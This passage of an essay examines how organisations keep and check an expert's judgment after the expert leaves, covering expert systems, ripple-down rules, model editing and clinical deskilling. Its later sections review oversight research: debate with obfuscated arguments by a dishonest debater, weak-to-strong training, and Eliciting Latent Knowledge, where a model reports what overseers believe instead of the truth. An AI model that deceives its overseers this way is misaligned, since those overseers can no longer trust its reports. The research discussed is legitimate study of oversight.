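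How much this leaves out depends on the purpose. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, complains that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and Bowers compares it to a digital clock that agrees with an analogue one but works quite differently inside. Both objections are serious for scientists who want to explain the mind. A plant that wants to know what its operator would have said can use a system that works differently from the operator, provided it has found out what makes their answers differ. The omission matters more to a teaching hospital, because students need the expert's reasons as well as verdicts that vary in the right way.

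### Tests that need the expert

Masking parts of a prompt, planting hints and inspecting internal activity require only the system, so they can wait. The expert's half of each comparison cannot. The order of the sessions matters too, because talking about reasons can change later judgments:

1. The expert gives verdicts on new cases without seeing the system's answers or discussing any of them.
2. Some weeks later, the expert judges a sample of the same cases again, in disguise and in a different order, which shows how much agreement any copy could reach.
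3. The expert judges pairs and unusual cases on which rival versions of the system disagree. This requires at least two rough versions before the expert leaves, since otherwise nobody knows which cases will separate them.
4. The expert works through cases with the information hidden, while somebody records each request.
5. Only then does the expert rate explanations, with false ones among them, and comment on the verdicts that surprised the engineers.

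Once an engineer has used one of the expert's verdicts to correct the program, that verdict is no longer a fair test of it, and after the last session nobody can supply a replacement. It is therefore worth setting aside some of the answers from every session, including verdicts on unusual cases, before anyone on the project sees them.

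## Maintaining a system after its expert has left

An organisation may keep using a system for many years after the last test session with its expert. During that time somebody will have to correct it, extend it and notice when its advice no longer applies. They can do this as long as other competent people still do the same work as the expert did, or results soon show which decisions were right.

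### Systems built because someone was leaving

In 1985 Aldo Cimino was about to retire from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years. He was the specialist its factories relied on when a hydrostatic sterilizer, a tall machine that heats sealed cans to kill bacteria, broke down. Engineers from Texas Instruments interviewed him and wrote about 150 rules for diagnosing faults, which factory staff could consult on a personal computer. Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, instead describes the system's job as gauging how long to cook the products. On either description, Campbell could check the advice against more than Cimino's opinion, by seeing whether a repaired sterilizer ran or by having a laboratory test whether a can was sterile.

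General Electric had begun a similar project a few years earlier with David Smith, its senior troubleshooter for diesel-electric locomotives, who was also close to retirement. The resulting program, DELTA, had more than 500 rules by 1983.

Many early accounts of expert systems came from people with a stake in them. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, collects success stories from businesses, and Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold the technology. In one chapter, an executive at the chemical company Du Pont says its seventy systems in routine use returned seven times their cost. A typical one took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. These figures may well be accurate, but they measure early savings. The book was published too early to show how well a system built in 1985 would work after the factory replaced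 its machines.

Later study has been less admiring. Oravec (2014), in *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)*, examines the Campbell system as part of a period when publicity about "canned experts" drove much of the development and critics often complained of hype. Oravec notes in an earlier paper that Campbell reportedly meant to replace Cimino with the system instead of training apprentices. An apprentice would have kept learning when a new model of sterilizer arrived, but the system's rules would stay the same until somebody changed them. Over time, a factory that relies on the rules may also stop producing people who can change them.

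### How stored judgment goes out of date

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their computers' components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand until John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON from the editors' knowledge. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. Most of the engineers assigned to maintain it knew little about AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over.

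XCON grew to 2,500 rules within a few years and to 6,200 by 1987, when its maintainers were changing about half of the rules every year, or roughly 60 a week. If every rule had been equally likely to change, only a quarter would have stayed the same for two years, and 3% for five. Some rules probably changed repeatedly while others never did, but an unmaintained copy would still have become useless quickly. The maintained system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language for its successor.

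DEC could keep up with its new products because the people who understood them worked for the same company. No single person could follow all the products, so DEC divided the rules into modules to let maintainers specialise. It also set up a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. The program had taken over much of the editors' work, but DEC still needed apprentices to maintain it.

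Judgment can also go out of date because the mix of cases changes. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine, drew largely on the knowledge of one physician, Jack Myers of the University of Pittsburgh. From the early 1970s, Myers and his colleagues wrote a profile of each disease, listing its findings and giving each finding two numbers. "Evoking strength" (0 to 5) was how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and "frequency" (1 to 5) was how often patients with the disease had it.

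A change in how common a disease is can make an evoking strength wrong without affecting the frequency. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 5% of other patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, the finding raises its probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If a vaccine then makes the disease a tenth as common, the same finding raises its probability only to 14%. The frequency is still 80%, but an evoking strength that Myers had set correctly would now be much too high. A successor with up-to-date figures for the disease could correct the evoking strength without knowing what Myers would have said.

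INTERNIST-1 was meant to reason through a whole case as a consultant would. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25, the hospital doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases in print found 35. Miller and his colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use, but they later reused its disease profiles in Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which doctors could consult like a reference book or ask for possible diagnoses.

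Using the profiles as a reference work also made it easier for other people to take them over. Nunzia Giuse and colleagues (1993) had seven internists each separately write a profile of one disease, an abscess near the kidney, from the same 109 articles. The internists chose the same findings far more often than expected by chance, which suggests that a group can maintain profiles based on published evidence. A number that came from Myers's own experience is harder to maintain because his successors have no article to consult.

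The expert's judgment would have changed even if the cases and equipment had not. Polit points out that experts learn, and that the people who maintain a system need to be able to add what the experts learn. If the furnace operator had stayed another ten years, a few thousand more batches would probably have changed some of the operator's verdicts. A program that perfectly matches the verdicts from the operator's last year at work may therefore disagree with what the operator would have said later.

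### Storing each correction as an exception

GARVAN-ES1, which interpreted thyroid blood tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, led its developers to a different way of making corrections. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. When it made a mistake, the team added the case to a collection, edited the rules, reran the collected cases and repaired whatever the edit had broken. The system had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and the team could develop only about two rules a day.

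Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to how experts explain their decisions. They argued that experts never report how they reach a decision, but justify why it is correct, and that the justification depends on the context. "Never" is too strong, given the evidence that people can report some of their thoughts while working, but the point about context is a good one. An expert who explains why a patient has disease A instead of disease B will mention what separates A from B, and has no reason to mention what rules out disease C. If an engineer then enters this explanation as a general rule for A, the rule will also apply to some patients who have C.

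Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification in the context where the expert gave it. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* also describes the method as a rejection of the idea of "mining" an expert's knowledge, an idea Forsythe had also criticised. Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with four patients from the Garvan data. In their example, T3 and FTI are measures of thyroid hormone, TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and numbers stand for the diagnoses.

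| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 | Case 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| TSH | Normal | High | High | Missing |
| Marked "sick" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marked "hypothyroid" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

When case 41 arrives, the program already has a rule that gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI are low. It also has an exception, which somebody added for case 25, that gives diagnosis 11 if TSH is high as well. The correction goes as follows:

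1. The program applies the rule and then its exception, and gives diagnosis 11.
2. The expert says that the diagnosis should be 15.
3. The program displays case 41 beside case 25 and shows where they differ.
4. The expert picks a difference that justifies the new diagnosis, in this case that the patient is sick.
5. The program stores "if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15" as an exception to the exception, together with case 41.

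Case 79 has no TSH result, so the high-TSH exception does not apply and the program gives diagnosis 32, which is also wrong. The expert compares it with case 2 and adds a second exception to the original rule. This part of the program now looks like this:

- If T3 and FTI are low, diagnosis 32 (case 2), except:
  - if TSH is high, diagnosis 11 (case 25), except:
    - if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15 (case 41);
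  - otherwise, if TSH is missing and the patient is sick and marked hypothyroid, diagnosis 14 (case 79).

A new exception can affect only cases that would otherwise have received their diagnosis from the rule it corrects, so nobody has to check the hundreds of other rules. But if the expert had instead edited the high-TSH rule to exclude sick patients, case 41 would have dropped back to diagnosis 32, which is also wrong, and the expert would have had to consider the cases under the rule for diagnosis 32 as well.

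When Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way, it needed about 550 rules, simpler than the old ones, and the rate of development rose from two rules a day to ten an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people rebuilding a system already know most of the answers it should give. The method's use in hospitals is better evidence. *Ripple down rules* describes PEIRS, a system for reporting on laboratory tests, which its expert built up by correcting wrong interpretations as a minor daily task. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton and colleagues report that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while its systems interpreted six million cases. Some of them worked for the company that sold the software, but the laboratory's staff probably wouldn't have written 550 rules a month if they had found it a burden.

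### What a correction still requires

The method protects old verdicts but does not ensure that a new exception is right. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between cases 41 and 25: the "sick" mark, a borderline-high TSH entry, and the "ovulatory" mark, which only case 25 has. An exception could require any one of these differences, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible rules, and all seven give the right diagnosis in both cases. Someone who knew no medicine could choose the absence of the "ovulatory" mark, and the program would accept it, although it might be as irrelevant as the supplier code at the furnace. Correcting ripple-down rules therefore still requires a pathologist, though not a knowledge engineer.

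When two cases have identical entries but need different diagnoses, the expert can add a new feature to the record. If a plant used this method for its furnace program, a colleague might add the smell of sulphur when a batch matched an earlier one in every recorded respect but needed a different diagnosis. Gaines and Compton note that a program learning from a fixed set of features can't do this.

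Such a program can still help if a successor has many cases with known answers. Gaines and Compton describe one called Induct, which proposes ripple-down rules automatically. For each possible condition, it calculates the probability that picking the same number of cases at random would do at least as well:

r = Σ C(s, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to s.

Here p is the share of all cases under consideration that have the target diagnosis, s is the number of cases the condition selects, c is how many of those have the diagnosis, and C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from s. Suppose 20% of the cases have the diagnosis, and a condition selects five cases, four of which have it. The probability is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

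This test guards against coincidences in small samples but not against surface patterns. At the furnace, the condition "supplier B" would pass because the operator held back all 200 of that supplier's batches. Gaines and Compton recommend having people write the rules while nobody is sure which features matter, and relying more on induction once the features are well defined and the database is large. For an organisation about to lose its expert, this means settling the list of features first.

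Successors also need to know when to check the system's work. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to build a program that flags cases beyond its competence and requests help. If the program worked well, the remaining staff could concentrate on a few doubtful cases instead of reviewing every report, though somebody competent would still have to answer each request.

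### Who may revise a dead expert's judgment

A colleague's authority to overrule the expert depends on why the organisation kept the system. Campbell wanted working sterilizers, so if one of Cimino's rules repeatedly led to the wrong repair, whoever was responsible for the sterilizers could properly replace that rule. An AI copy of a jade carver, by contrast, is meant to preserve one person's choices. A former apprentice can report what the master taught, but has no special authority to decide what the master would have preferred in a new style.

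Some revisions bring a system closer to its expert's judgment. If an engineer typed 0.9 where the expert had said 0.6, anyone with the interview notes can correct it. Updating a rule when the facts have changed takes more guesswork. MYCIN's rule against tetracycline for young children exists to protect their teeth, and only someone who knows this could work out how to change the rule if a version were made that did not stain them. A successor who changes a rule because they think the expert was wrong is replacing the expert's judgment with their own, which may be better.

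It therefore helps to record who made each change, when, and for which of these reasons. MYCIN's team stored authors and dates with its rules, but editing a rule directly erases the old version unless someone archives it. Ripple-down rules normally leave the old rule in place and add exceptions to it. An engineer could run the program once with every exception and once with only those that date from before the expert left, then compare the answers. Similarly, common-law judges who "distinguish" an earlier decision leave it standing and explain why the new case differs.

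Dated exceptions also let an organisation measure how much of a revised system is still the expert's. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases in a month, 900 get their answers from rules the expert approved and 100 from later exceptions. The successors then decided a tenth of the cases. The other 900 answers are still what the expert's version would have given, though the expert might have changed some of those rules too. A label such as "Cimino's rules of 1985, as revised by the maintenance department" would be more accurate than Cimino's name alone. Before leaving, an expert could also name the colleagues whose corrections to trust and mark the rules most likely to need changing.

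### Editing a rule and retraining a model

Corrections are harder to confine in a system that has no separate rules. In a model of the judge, changing the weight on one cue changes the prediction for every case in which that cue is not zero. In a language model fine-tuned on an expert's answers, further training on a few corrected cases may change the answers to very different cases. If retraining made only 1% of the interpretations wrong in a system as busy as GARVAN-ES1, it would cause about 60 new errors a year, and nobody could tell in advance which cases they would affect.

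Model editing, which Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, tries to avoid this by changing a few weights directly. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested such methods under more realistic conditions. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with roughly 96% in earlier reports, mainly because earlier tests had given the model the correct answer's preceding words as it produced the answer. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods were failing badly by the 1,000th. By comparison, XCON's maintainers were changing about 3,000 rules a year.

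The method of retraining also matters. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on correct answers with reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities better for similar performance on a new task. An organisation with quick and clear outcomes could use them as rewards. Otherwise, somebody competent has to mark the new answers, just as DAgger needs someone to label the situations a clone gets into.

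If the expert's guidance is in a prompt, a successor can edit it as easily as a rule. But the effect of an edit isn't confined to particular cases, as it is with ripple-down rules. The model reads the whole prompt for every case, so a sentence meant for one kind of batch may affect the verdict on another.

Retraining is still the better choice when nearly everything changes at once. If a plant replaces its furnace and every flame burns a different colour, correcting the old program batch by batch could take hundreds of exceptions, while a few hundred new batches with known results might be enough to fit a new model. Exceptions can also be repetitive, because a fact that matters under ten rules may need ten entries.

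For any kind of system, an organisation can keep a file of cases with agreed answers and rerun the system on them after every change, as the MYCIN and GARVAN teams did. But those answers go out of date too. When an updated program gives a different answer from one agreed ten years ago, either could be wrong, and someone who understands the work has to decide which to correct.

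## What can be checked when no expert remains

An organisation may eventually have nobody who understands the work well enough to make that decision. Its last competent people may retire, as the original expert did, or lose the skill while still in the job because the system now does the work that kept them in practice.

### Losing skill by using the system

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of loss among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system's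 introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers suspect that doctors who often have help become less focused without it, but the study was not designed to show the cause. It did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists changes in the patients and the season as other possible explanations. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres examined 795 people in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those examined with AI. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the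 result, but the researchers could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. This is a reason for caution, because a heavier workload or healthier patients would lower both rates, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower the rate without AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, so it doesn't refute the researchers' explanation. But it does support the warning from Venet Osmani, a clinical AI specialist, in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

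A Norwegian trial later found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

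| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they still had AI on other days, so the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it and may have had little to lose when it was removed.

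The evidence is more encouraging for trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with such a system later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six people. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is similarly positive about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors usually improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

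All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. When a plant leaves its verdicts to a program, its staff lose that practice altogether. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Operators' control skills decline without use, yet they have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Newcomers may never acquire this knowledge, since it comes from trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

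Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed a computer because it decides better than people do, the person monitoring it can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A program that copies the furnace operator is easier to check at first, because the operator's colleagues still judge flames themselves. They will probably lose that ability after some years of reading the program's output off a screen.

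### A recipe with something missing

The United States had to recover a lost skill when it tried to resume making a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its nuclear warheads. Production had stopped in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, decided to make more Fogbank for an ageing warhead called the W76. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory as saying that "most personnel involved with the original production process were no longer available". The new team used historical records to rebuild the process in a new plant.

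The product had faults the team could not explain until they found that modern purification was removing an impurity the old process had left in. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that change. The original makers had not known this, so they had never written it down, tested for it or controlled it. Once the new team understood the impurity's role, they worked out how much was needed, added it on purpose and monitored it.

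Interviewing the original makers before they retired would not have revealed the impurity because, like the people who used a short wire in early gas lasers, they did not know why their process worked. The new team's process was better by the obvious measure but worse at producing what they needed, and anyone cleaning up an expert's record could make the same mistake. The team could recover because they could test the product against its requirements, and a faulty batch failed. If a program reproduced a judgment nobody could test, no failed test would reveal the error.

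People disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. It says that NNSA lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material, but it also blames management, because the new plant opened about a year late and NNSA didn't use an existing pilot plant to test the process as planned. NNSA, whose reply appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), denied that it had lost the recipe and said only that retirements had complicated the work. That denial is compatible with the Los Alamos account, because NNSA could have had the whole written recipe, which never mentioned what the impurity did.

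The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already argued that such losses could go much further. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on interviews with designers to argue that documents and computer programs alone cannot sustain the field. Designers also need to judge which calculations to trust, which they learn by working with experienced colleagues and seeing predictions tested. If testing stops and the designers retire without successors, that judgment could disappear. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nuclear weapons could in this sense be uninvented. Fogbank supports them only in part, because NNSA eventually managed to make it again. Lost skill may usually be recoverable with effort, provided people can tell when they have recovered it.

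### The sceptical argument

Suppose nobody can tell. A sceptic could then argue against relying on any copy of a departed expert:

1. Only a competent judge can tell whether the system decides a new case as the expert would have.
2. No competent judge remains.
3. Therefore nobody can tell whether the system decides a new case as the expert would have.
4. If nobody can tell this, trust in the system's decision has no ground.
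5. Therefore trust in the system on new cases has no ground.

The argument works only if "can tell" means the same thing in steps 1 and 4. If it means judging the case itself, step 1 is plausible but step 4 is false. Patients can't judge whether a surgeon is right to operate, but they can have good reason to trust her because of her past results and because examiners passed her. If "can tell" means having any evidence, step 4 is plausible but step 1 is false, because people can have this indirect evidence without being competent in the work.

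So the argument fails as a proof, but the sceptic can still make a narrower claim, that the indirect evidence never covers the cases that matter. Each of the five candidates for such evidence does fail in some cases.

### Outcomes and sealed cases

The most familiar substitute for an expert's review is checking results. If a program passes 300 batches and none cracks, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such batches would crack, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 sound batches in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 batches without a crack. A machine that breaks down once in ten years won't produce enough cases in anyone's lifetime. Results also can't serve as a check when they arrive too late, as with life insurance, or when the decision prevents them, as when the plant never pours the batches it holds back. They also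 don't show whether the program decides as the expert would have, such as whether a jade carver would have stopped cutting.

Sealed test cases are the expert's verdicts that the project set aside before the expert left and has never used. They do measure agreement with the expert. By the same arithmetic, 300 matches out of 300 would show that the system disagrees with the expert on fewer than 1% of similar cases.

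Each use makes a sealed set less reliable. Suppose engineers have 20 versions of a program, each of which really matches the expert on 90% of cases, and they pick the one that scores best on 100 sealed cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, luck will typically raise the winner's score to about 95% or 96%. It is safer to divide the cases into packets and open each packet only once, for a system that is otherwise finished. The packets should also preserve each case as fully as possible, with film, sound and a physical sample if one will keep, because a later system that looks at the flame can't be tested on a case stored only as six numbers on a form.

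Sealed cases can't cover kinds of cases that first arose after the expert left, and some of the expert's verdicts will be out of date. Pairs of cases that differ in a single feature extend the coverage, but only to changes that somebody thought of while the expert was still there to judge them.

### Independently built systems

A verdict deserves more trust if two systems reach it by different methods. If each system is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated, only about 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. If they make all the same errors, 10% of those verdicts will be wrong, so their agreement adds nothing.

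Real systems make errors that are partly independent and partly shared. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. When all the versions were run on a million test cases, several failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

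In a program that copies an expert, the source of the knowledge matters more than who wrote the code. Ten models trained on the furnace's 500 files could all learn the supplier rule. A plant would do better with one program built from interviews, another from the files and a third from later results. Their disagreements would be their most useful output, because staff could spend their limited time on the doubtful batches. But if no competent person remains, a disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong about what the operator would have said. And if the operator never mentioned smell and nobody recorded it, all three may give the same wrong answer.

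### Debate before a judge who is not an expert

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a layperson to settle such disagreements in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, attack each other's claims, and try to persuade a judge who could not have answered the question alone. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, one debater may claim that a long contract allows a sale. If the other replies that clause 14 forbids it, the judge needs to read only clause 14. The paper also includes a mathematical argument that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. Given just one side's proof, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

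Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about long stories, each with two possible answers. Only the debaters had read the story, but the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of language model judges from 48% to 76%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that people judging debates between humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they consulted a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

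The judges in these experiments lacked information but not skill, and could have answered most of the questions if someone had given them the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also included tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had no extra information but were more capable than the judge. On those tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a side that is 400 points stronger normally wins about ten games in eleven. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in their debate game and less than 14% of the time in their three other games. All these experiments used models that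 are now well behind the best, but newer models would not remove the gap between a skilled debater and an unskilled judge.

When a plant has lost its operator's skill, debate between two programs could still help settle disputes that come down to something anyone can check, such as whether the operator once held back a batch with the same readings. It fails when the last step depends on an expert's perception. If the dispute is over whether the flame is a dull or a bright orange, a judge who has never learned the difference can only guess. Barnes and Christiano (2020) identified another weakness, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it contains an error but can't find it to show the judge.

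### Weak supervisors for strong models

The remaining substitute accepts that the supervisors are less competent than the system and asks whether they can train it anyway. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then calculated how much of the difference in ability the large model had recovered:

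(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's. But on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the tested task closest to expert judgment, simple training on a weaker model's labels recovered only about 10%.

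The method draws out what the strong model has already learned. A model trained on a great deal of text about grammar needs only a hint that the task is about grammar. It is much less likely to have learned how one furnace operator judged a flame, and even the strongest models in *TASTE* agreed only modestly with experienced researchers. The strong model may also learn any mistake that all its supervisors share, such as a belief that supplier A's batches are safe. The plant could not calculate how much of the gap it had closed, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, which here are the missing expert's verdicts.

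### Knowing something and reporting it

Even if a model contains an accurate picture of what the expert would have said, someone still has to get the model to report it honestly. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The AI may have information showing that the diamond is gone, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

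They could train it to answer questions by rewarding correct answers in cases where they know the truth. At least two ways of answering would earn full marks:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI itself believes about the diamond and reports it.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that.

The two give the same answers whenever people are right, and therefore in every case the owners can mark. They give different answers when the camera deceives people, which is when the owners most need the truth. As in the furnace problem, two rules fit every file. A program trained on questions that the plant's remaining staff can answer might likewise learn to report what the staff think the operator would have said. The staff would be pleased with its answers, even though they would be worthless on any batch the staff misjudge.

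Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, and for each of the many they considered, they described a way it might still produce the human simulator. Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success with an ordinary case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for the right answer in the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those they had used to develop it. So the true answer can be recoverable from a model's internal activity even when the model gives a false one. But the researchers needed questions with known answers to find it. A plant would have to collect these from the operator and set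 aside some difficult ones to check that the method still works on questions too hard for its staff.

The sceptic's narrower claim therefore holds only for cases that are unlike anything the expert judged, have no clear outcome, and depend on a perception that no remaining person shares. For those cases, an organisation needs people who have the expert's skill.

### Learning the skill back from the machine

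If the experts are gone but the program still works, other people might be able to learn from it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in AlphaZero's internal activity. They searched for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from the weaker ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a less advanced version of the program improved at relevant positions after learning from examples of the concept, and if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

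The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's surprising style. There is broader evidence from the game of Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals over 71 years and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after programs surpassed them.

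This would be harder for a plant's workers than it was for the grandmasters. The grandmasters already understood chess deeply, so a few examples were enough to suggest an idea, whereas someone who had never judged a flame would start with much less knowledge. AlphaZero's strength was also beyond dispute, but a copy of the furnace operator may contain errors, and a learner who studies it will pick them up, including any reliance on the supplier code. People who learned only from the program are therefore not an independent check on it. They gradually become one as they handle the metal, see which batches crack and notice smells that the program has no sensor for.

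Preventing the loss of a skill is easier than making up for it afterwards. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

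When the machine is better, practicing without it leads to worse results. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in ordinary use, every 100 colonoscopies that doctors perform unaided to stay in practice would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas. Where a decision can wait a minute, the trainee can avoid most of this harm by writing down a verdict before seeing the system's. At a plant, a trainee who did this for two batches each working day would judge about 500 a year, as many as the operator left on file. The record would also show when the trainee's verdicts began to differ from the program's.

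Trainees also copy the expert imperfectly. If each generation matches the one before on 95% of yes-or-no verdicts, and the errors are unrelated, the third generation will match the expert on about 86%. An organisation that wants one person's exact choices should therefore keep the sealed cases as well. Trainees should ideally start while the expert is still at work, so they can compare their verdicts with the expert's and ask about any that differ.
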